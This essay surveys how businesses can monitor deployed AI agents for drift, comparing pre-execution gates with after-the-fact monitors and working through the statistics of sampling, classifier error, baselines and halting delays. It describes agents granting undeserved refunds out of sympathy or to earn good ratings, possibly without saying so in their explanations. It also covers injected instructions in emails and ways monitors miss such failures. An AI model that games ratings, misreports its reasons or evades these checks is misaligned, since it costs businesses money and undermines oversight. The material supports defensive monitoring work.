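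Huk's runtime has an optional check for contradictions between an agent's explanation and its proposed action, such as claiming to reduce risk while borrowing money to buy more. A refund granted out of sympathy involves no such contradiction. The credit program's check is closer to what the wedding case needs because it looks for improper reasons, such as a customer's threat to leave. By default, it flags the decision for review without blocking it.

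Huk's table of responses has no row for environmental drift. In the accompanying text, Huk suggests escalation-only status when conditions are uncertain and the agent may be behaving correctly. A fall in the agent's own confidence triggers that status, but an advertising agent's confidence has no reason to fall if the agent has no information that its customers have become less valuable. Huk also cautions that a poorly calibrated model may report 95% confidence in a wrong proposal. The trigger should be the return on the agent's purchases, which is closer to what the bidding program uses. However, that program then suspends the agent instead of moving it to escalation-only status.

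None of the three statuses lowers a limit. If customers are now worth $4 and the bid cap is $5 per customer, the simplest response is to reduce the cap to $4 or less and let the agent keep buying. In Huk's design, that requires a new contract, with human review and a shadow test. Huk suggests tightening limits temporarily during a revision, but a person would have to do it. A breaker that could switch to a stricter cap approved in advance would act faster, and a person would still have to restore the old one.

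The responses to semantic drift also differ. The governance document prescribes degraded status, which removes one capability, while the refund program suspends the agent entirely. An agent in degraded status can still answer questions, but either response stops all refunds. If the agent pays 90 deserved refunds and 10 undeserved ones a week, all 100 are blocked in both cases.

Escalation-only status may suit this case better. At five minutes per refund, a clerk could review all 100 in a little over eight hours a week and pay the 90 customers who deserve the money. The shop would have to raise the agent's escalation budget or spread out the requests, a minor change at this volume. A business with 10,000 refunds a week would need about 20 full-time clerks, and might prefer to block refunds for a day while it looks for the cause.

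### What it costs to find semantic drift

When a rule depends on something the business doesn't record as a number, a person or a program has to read the explanations. *DIR-minified* uses cheaper language models for this. The governance document rejects general-purpose models because the story about the wedding might sway them too. It recommends a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that returns only a verdict and a confidence score. For smaller teams, it suggests that people read a random 5–10% of the accepted records in each window.

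Random review can easily miss a low rate of violations. If 3% of refunds break the rule, a random sample of 50 records has about a 22% chance (0.97^50) of including no violations. A reviewer needs 99 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three minutes per record, reviewing 99 takes about five hours, compared with two and a half for 50.

The chance of finding a violation depends on the number of records sampled, not the percentage. Ten percent of a window of 1,000 refunds is 100 records, enough to find a violation most of the time. Ten percent of a window of 100 is ten records, and there is a 74% chance that none of them is a violation.

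Detecting a change in the rate is harder than finding one violation. Suppose the shop raises an alarm whenever a review of 50 records finds two or more. If violations rise from 3% to 6%, a review will trigger the alarm 81% of the time. But it will also trigger the alarm 44% of the time when the rate is still 3%. Combining several weeks of reviews would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

A classifier can read every record, but most of its alarms may be wrong. Suppose it flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of proper refunds (its specificity). If 2% of refunds are violations, the results for 1,000 refunds are:

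| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Proper refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. The classifier still saves a lot of work if a person checks its alarms. Reading the 67 flagged records takes about three and a half hours and finds 18 of the 20 violations, while reading 67 random records in the same time finds one or two.

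Problems arise when the classifier's verdicts go directly to the monitor, as Huk proposes. The monitor would record a violation rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, so a breaker set at 5% would trip even though the agent was well below the limit. The business can correct for known errors with the formula

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate),

where the false alarm rate is the share of proper refunds that the classifier flags. Here this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But the correction is fragile. If customers start writing differently and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 4.3%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

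The classifier also needs training examples. To collect 500 real violations at a rate of 2%, people would have to label about 25,000 randomly chosen records, which would take 1,250 hours at three minutes each. Inventing complaints would take less work, but they might not resemble those of real customers.

A business could also use both methods. glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* describes a support service in which a language model judges every conversation and people review a few of them each week. The service uses the human verdicts to measure the error in the automatic ones. For refunds, the simplest version of this method takes the share of all refunds that the classifier flags and subtracts the classifier's average error on the refunds people reviewed.

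With the classifier above, this simple correction would make the estimate less precise than human review alone. If people review 100 records, their verdicts alone estimate the violation rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, because the classifier makes so many mistakes that its average error is hard to measure. If the classifier's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, the corrected estimate's standard error would fall to about 1.1 points, which is better than human review alone.

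## What monitoring after execution adds to checks before it: the evidence of 2026

Huk's gate checks decisions "individually and statelessly", but a fair test of what monitors add would compare them with the best gate a business could reasonably have. That gate would contain every written rule and keep a record of what the agent has already done.

### Four reasons why harm gets past a gate

| Reason | Example | What could catch it |
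|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | A refund for a 30-hour delay, when the policy requires more than 48 hours | A gate with the rule in its code |
| No memory | A $50 refund that takes the month's total past a $5,000 budget | A gate that keeps a running total |
| Unknown outcome | A sale that ends in a chargeback, when the cardholder's bank reverses the payment weeks later | A monitor, once the outcome arrives |
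| Shifted distribution | Approval of 70% of borderline claims, up from 50% | A monitor, or a gate that enforces an average |

A missing rule is the easiest of these to fix, and adding it can also help the agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tests in which the environment accepted actions that broke policy, some of which silently corrupted the records and left the agent unable to complete its task. Blocking the policy-breaking actions with ordinary code could raise the share of tasks completed.

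Memory of earlier decisions matters when a decision is harmless alone but not in combination with them. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a $4,800 transfer. One such transfer is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold. A gate that counts recent transfers to each destination could stop the later ones.

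A gate can't check an action's outcome, however much memory it has, because the outcome doesn't exist when the gate has to decide. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes the same limit in programs that correct biased decisions. One common measure of fairness compares approval rates among people who deserved approval, but who deserved it is known only after the program has decided.

When the distribution of an agent's decisions shifts, each decision is still defensible on its own. For example, a reviewer might accept either verdict on whether the customer or the courier broke a vase. The problem shows up in the share of claims the agent approves.

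Huk's three demonstration programs fit this scheme. The refund program, Decision Intelligence Runtime's *Sample 37*, is a case of a missing rule, since the gate could have enforced the 48-hour limit itself. The bidding program, *Sample 38*, is also a missing-rule case as coded, because the gate could have rejected any bid above the customer value in the settings. But a real advertiser would not know that value for months, so in practice the problem would be a case of an unknown outcome.

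The discount program supports Huk's argument best of the three, because no single offer is wrong. But the question in Decision Intelligence Runtime's *Sample 36* is whether profits can decay when the gate has no rule on the average discount. A gate with memory could calculate that average before accepting each offer. So none of the three programs contains a failure that only a monitor could have caught.

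### Gates that remember

Huk leaves trends out of the gate, the check that runs before execution, because checking them there would add delay and require complicated record-keeping. But Huk's own starter contract for a trading agent includes a limit on daily losses, which no gate can enforce without a record of the day's trades. If the monitor recalculates after every decision and updates the agent's status before the next one, the monitor and gate together already work as a gate that takes past decisions into account.

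For the shop that averages discounts over its last 100 orders, the monitor suspends the agent after the 29th discount of 14.9%. A gate that calculated the same average would refuse the 29th, a difference of one order and about $7. Huk's worry about delay is more serious when many copies of an agent work at once, because each decision must then wait until the gate has added the previous one to the total.

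*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a gate with memory can do. The system, developed mainly at Google, creates a new policy for each task. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, a plain list of permitted tools would let the agent send any sum to anyone. Sapien's policy makes the agent read the transaction history first, then permits a payment only if the recipient and the amount appear in last week's transactions. A language model writes the policy before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email that the agent reads later can't change the rules.

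Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent completely, and checked whether each policy left any way to carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one set of test tasks and 62–85% on a set of longer tasks. On the longer tasks, they stopped about twice as many attacks as lists of permitted tools did. With each of four models, the agent's success rate stayed within a few percent of its rate without the gate. *Tether* (2026) instead runs each proposed action in an isolated environment, observes the effects, and then applies rules that take earlier actions into account. On coding tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope and fewer than 5% of harmless cases.

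Both systems address attacks and unauthorized actions rather than gradual losses. Each of Sapien's policies covers one task, so when an agent serves 500 subscribers, Sapien checks each case without considering the others. It also doesn't check whether the request itself is appropriate, so if the request is to keep a subscriber, a 14.9% discount is legitimate.

A gate can also keep an average within bounds. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study programs that monitor a series of yes-or-no decisions and sometimes reverse one. A simple version intervenes only when the share of approvals is about to leave the permitted range. If the range is 40–60% and the agent has approved 40 of 100 cases, the program turns the next refusal into an approval, because 40 of 101 would be below 40%. An energy shield intervenes more gradually, reversing decisions at random with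 a probability that rises as the share moves away from its target. Cano and colleagues prove that this can keep the share within its range with high probability.

An energy shield could keep a refund agent's approval rate steady, but it has no information about which approvals are wrong. Suppose 100 borderline claims arrive and 50 of them deserve a refund. A drifting agent approves those 50 and 20 others. To bring the rate back to 50%, the shield has to reverse 20 of the 70 approvals. If it picks them at random, it refuses about 14 customers who deserve a refund, and about 14 who don't deserve one still get paid. The main proofs also assume that the agent's own approval rate is constant. Drift changes that rate, and Cano and colleagues note that the guarantees are weaker when the rate changes.

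A monitor that alerts a person avoids this arbitrary rationing, because the person can look for the cause. A monitor can also be applied to past decisions. If a shop discovers in June that many refunds since March went to the same few addresses, it can search its old records for that pattern, while a gate can apply the new rule only to future refunds. But if the business can measure something at the moment of decision and has thought of a limit for it, the limit belongs in the gate, which prevents the loss instead of reporting it afterward.

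### What the simulations of 2026 measured

In *Agent Drift*, Abhishek Rath simulated 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, with a median length of 127 interactions. A score from 0 to 1 combined 12 measures of stability, such as which tools the agents used and how often a person had to step in. The baseline was the first 20 interactions of each workflow. The score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and in half the cases it did so between interactions 52 and 114. Simulated agents that had drifted badly completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

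Rath simulated the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models instead of observing agents at work. The paper's very small p-values don't make up for this, because the designer of a simulation can generate as many cases as they want. The figure of 73 also depends on the threshold Rath chose. The paper's formal definition of drift requires a score below 0.75 in three successive windows. At the early rate of decline Rath reports, 0.08 per 50 interactions, a score takes about 60 more interactions to fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

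Simulated figures can be mistaken for observations once other papers cite them. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent without adaptive supervision breaks at least one safety constraint within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. Under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", they cite Rath's work, which they describe as a simulation, and a two-week laboratory exercise in which people tried to make real agents fail. Neither is good evidence of how quickly an ordinary refund agent would drift.

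Marín and Chaudhary's own system, RiskGate, permits an action only if its estimate of the agent's competence exceeds its estimate of hidden risk by a safety margin. Hidden risk has three parts: changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of customer groups, and suspicious sequences such as the five transfers. To measure changes in behaviour, RiskGate uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how common each type of action was before (p_i) with how common it is now (q_i):

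D = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i).

If the share of complaints that end in a refund rises from 5% to 10%, then D = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.021. D is the average evidence from each new complaint, on the same logarithmic scale as the CUSUM's likelihood ratio. The discount example needed a total of 5 on that scale and averaged 0.5 per order, so ten orders were enough. At 0.021 per complaint, reaching 5 takes about 240 complaints. Yes-or-no decisions about uncommon events carry much less information than the sizes of discounts, whatever method the monitor uses.

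Marín and Chaudhary leave the empirical evaluation of RiskGate to later work, so its false alarm rate is unknown. That rate matters because RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten limits but never loosen them. A series of false alarms could leave a healthy agent allowed to do almost nothing.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a financial institution's inventory of 17 agents, some of which relied on others. When one agent failed its checks, the software blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. In a second test, the researchers introduced drift into some simulated agents' reasoning. The monitor flagged all of these agents and none of the approved agents that still reasoned normally. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed both the drift and the normal variation, so this result is weak evidence about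 real agents.

Their result on false alarms is more useful. One common method sets the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline data. It wrongly flagged about 90% of the sound agents in the highest risk tier, because it set the threshold on samples of a different size from those in the live test. The same mistake is easy to make when monitoring discounts. Suppose the baseline is 500 discounts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between the averages of two halves has a standard error of 0.18 points, so a three-sigma threshold is 0.54 points. If the live monitor then compares batches of 25 discounts with the full baseline, the standard error is 0.41 points, and about 19% of normal batches will trigger an alarm instead of the intended 0.3%. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid the problem by setting the threshold with the same calculation that the live test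 uses.

Research on how agents behave over time is scarce. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) screened 4,767 records on the validation of agents and related systems for *Beyond Component Testing* and kept 262 papers. Only 14 of these mainly concerned whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in tests. The low count is probably not an accident, since one of the main search queries was specifically for drift. But a single reviewer did the screening, and the review counts papers without grading them. Its coverage also ends in March 2026, just before Huk's scheme and most of the work described here appeared.

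### What nobody has measured in deployed agents

Some studies do use records of real work. *ContextEcho* (2026) released 57 long coding sessions from 29 donors and found that models from ten organizations could lose their usual helpful-assistant manner during such sessions. Showing a model one example exchange restored it. However, the comparison of models rests mainly on one session, and the study measures the style of replies, which can change without affecting decisions such as whether to refuse an undeserved refund.

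Other evidence is more limited. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports good accuracy for its drift detector, but on an artificial test set. The detector had not yet been studied with real users over time, partly because its users were its own developers and one small private deployment. One of the datasets in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) consists of a single author's private conversations with AI assistants. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tested real models but ran each task only four times, which can show how stable a flaw is but not whether it grows over months.

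According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion, and it covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. It gives each session a category and a severity level, so it is more like a pre-execution check run late than a monitor of aggregate behavior. These records could be used to test whether minor problems became more common over the five months, but the article doesn't include that analysis.

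None of these works follows an agent for several months as it grants refunds, sets discounts or places bids, and compares its decisions with what they eventually cost. Nobody can therefore say from published data how often such agents drift, how fast, or what share of a monitor's alarms would be correct. A useful study would need the complete decision log, the later outcomes, and a fixed set of test cases that researchers run on the agent every week. It should also replay the log through a gate with memory to measure how many losses the gate would have prevented.

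Many businesses may not have the records that monitoring requires. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, finds that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce these records.

### The case for detecting failures in real time

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) argues that businesses should detect agents' failures while the agents are working. Automated monitors would flag anomalies in each agent's behaviour and either stop the agent or call a person. The need is greatest when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, and the agent has wide powers, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Payments count as irreversible in this framework, so a refund agent with a lasting memory meets two of these conditions even if each refund is small.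 Because no single control catches every failure, the report recommends checks before actions, during them, and across several steps.

It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) add that storing every step of an agent's work is impractical for a business such as a bank. They recommend monitoring riskier agents more heavily and running a check that needs little computing on everything, with more intensive analysis only for what that check flags. Anthropic used this two-stage approach to cut the computing cost of one of its safety filters from 23% of the cost of running the model to about 1%.

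The computing power needed to monitor for drift depends on what the monitor reads. Recalculating an average discount after each order takes almost none, so a shop gains nothing by waiting for a monthly report. Using a language model to read every explanation takes a lot, so a first check that needs little computing power would help.

Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that businesses should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted. This is a good argument for keeping full records and having people read some of them, but a weaker one for monitoring whether an average crosses a threshold, because somebody has to predict which average will matter.

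Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, go further than the objection and prove, within a mathematical model, that detection can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so its conclusion is unsurprising. It applies well to one catastrophic transfer, but drift consists of many small losses. Even if the shop never recovers the first 50 bad refunds, stopping the agent at that point prevents the next 950.

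### The loss before a halt

How much speed is worth depends on a simple product:

loss before the halt = decisions per hour × hours until detection and halt × average loss per decision.

The average covers all of the agent's decisions, including the harmless ones. For the shop with 1,000 orders a day at $100 each, a rise in the average discount from 8% to 10% costs $2 per order. The advertising agent wins 200 customers a day and loses $1 on each, but the business doesn't find out about the loss for 90 days.

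| Case | Decisions per hour | Hours until halt | Loss per decision | Loss before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts, automatic halt | 42 | 0.6 | $2 | about $50 |
| Discounts, halt after 12 more hours | 42 | 12.6 | $2 | about $1,050 |
| Discounts, monthly report | 42 | 720 | $2 | $60,000 |
| Advertising, 90-day outcomes | 8.3 | 2,160 | $1 | $18,000 |

The automatic halt assumes the stricter CUSUM from earlier, which needs about 24 orders to detect the change. If its alarm goes off in the evening and nobody acts until the next morning, the shop loses about twenty times as much during the wait as it did before the alarm. Such a shop should improve its night-time response before looking for a better statistical test.

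Separating the sources of delay makes this clearer. Let *n* be the number of decisions the test needs, *r* the number of decisions per hour, *c* the loss per decision, and W the hours spent waiting for outcomes and for someone to act. The loss is then

c × (n + rW).

The cost of waiting grows with the agent's speed, but the cost of the test, c × n, stays the same. If the shop's orders increase tenfold, the 12-hour wait costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, while the test still costs about $50.

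The formula assumes that the loss per decision jumps to its new level at once. If the average discount rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the extra cost is $100 on the first day, $200 on the second, and $2,000 on the twentieth, when the average reaches 10% and the total extra cost reaches $21,000. Gradual drift does less harm per day at first, but it is harder for a monitor to detect, so the losses have more time to add up.

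### What an average can hide

A monitor can miss losses that move to a category it doesn't track. In Project Vend, for example, discounts fell while refunds and store credits rose. Even if a monitor adds up all three, the agent could promise free express delivery, and the cost would appear in the shipping budget. Profit per customer is harder to evade because it includes costs that nobody thought to list.

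Averages can also hide what happens to a small group. Suppose a shop normally approves 60% of claims. Among 1,000 recent claims, the agent approved 20 of the 50 from customers who wrote in Spanish (40%) and 570 of the other 950 (60%). The overall rate is 59%, a fall of one point that chance could easily explain. RiskGate's test compares each group with everyone else. Here it gives a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 7.1, or z = −2.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 200 tests.

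The shop probably didn't plan to test only this group, so the result is less clear than it looks. If it runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5% level, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The standard correction requires a z-score beyond about 3.0, so the shop would miss this difference and need more claims to confirm it. Marín and Chaudhary also describe how monitoring can harm small groups. A group with little data gets stricter thresholds, these block more of its requests, and the system counts the blocked requests as further signs of abnormal behaviour.

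A baseline drawn from the agent's own records can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. Rath's baseline has this weakness. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, which has the same weakness. If an agent gave everyone 14.9% off from its first day, that discount would count as normal, and the monitor would raise an alarm when the agent stopped giving it to everyone.

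AWS also advises businesses to keep updating the baseline, weekly for agents that change often and monthly or less often for stable ones. Its reasoning is sound, since a business changes and a fixed baseline will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But regular updates can hide slow drift by making it part of the baseline. Suppose the average discount at a smaller shop with 100 orders a day starts at 8% and rises by 0.04 percentage points a week. Weekly averages differ by chance with a standard error of 0.11 points, so a three-sigma alarm that compares each week with the last goes off at a change of 0.32 points and will rarely react to the trend. After a year, the average discount has reached about 10.1%. An alarm that compared each week with the original 8% would probably have gone off within the first two months.

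A fixed limit alongside the rolling baseline would catch the accumulated change. Legitimate changes can still go through if a person has to approve any baseline that has moved more than half a point from the original.

### Working out which drift it is

When an alarm goes off, the business still has to find the cause. AWS warns that teams which confuse changes in the inputs with changes in the agent's performance will apply the wrong remedy. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 complaints about late parcels each month, and refunds rise from 135 to 220. These invented figures show three ways in which that could happen:

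| Type of complaint | Last month | Slower courier | Agent yields to pleas | Agent seeks good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 48 hours late | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Less late, emotional message | 9 of 180 | 8 of 160 | 94 of 180 | 26 of 180 |
| Less late, plain message | 36 of 720 | 32 of 640 | 36 of 720 | 104 of 720 |
| Total refunds | 135 | 220 | 220 | 220 |

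The shop should first check the mix of cases by applying last month's refund rates to this month's complaints and comparing the result with the actual number of refunds. Last month the agent refunded 90% of long delays and 5% of shorter ones. If there are now 200 long delays and 800 shorter ones, those rates predict 220 refunds, so the change in the mix explains the whole rise. The agent is behaving as before, and the drift is environmental. In the other two cases, the old rates predict 135 refunds, and the remaining 85 come from the agent treating the same kinds of delay differently.

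Market data can then help explain a change in the mix. If other shops that use the same courier also report longer delays, the courier is the likely cause. If only this shop's parcels are late, the problem is probably in its own warehouse, and a new courier would not help.

To tell semantic drift from optimization drift, the shop can compare refund rates for emotional messages, such as those about ruined weddings, with rates for plain ones. If the extra refunds go almost entirely to customers who send emotional messages, semantic drift is the natural explanation. If the refund rate rises equally for both, the wording isn't the cause, and optimization drift becomes more plausible. The agent's stated reasons may support semantic drift if they mention the customer's distress, or optimization drift if they mention the hope of a good rating.

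These signs can mislead. An agent that seeks good ratings might find that distressed customers leave the warmest reviews, and so give them most of its extra refunds. The figures would match the "yields to pleas" column even though ratings caused the refunds, and the agent's explanations might not mention ratings. To tell the two causes apart, an engineer could run the same complaints through a copy of the agent whose history contains no ratings. If the copy still refunds the emotional complaints, the failure can occur without ratings.

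The mix can also change in a way the shop doesn't record. If more customers order for weddings in June, the agent will get more emotional messages, and a short delay will do more real harm. The agent may be making more exceptions for good reasons, but the records of delays will show only that it is breaking the 48-hour rule more often. Someone would have to read a sample of the complaints, and perhaps call a few customers, to find out whether the exceptions were justified.

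The shop can limit the damage before it has a diagnosis. If it adds the 48-hour rule to the gate, the extra refunds stop in both cases where the agent's behaviour has changed. An agent that seeks ratings may then look for another way to earn them, such as store credits, so the shop still needs to change the agent's goal. If the courier is slower, the new rule will do little, because the shop has promised to pay most of the refunds.
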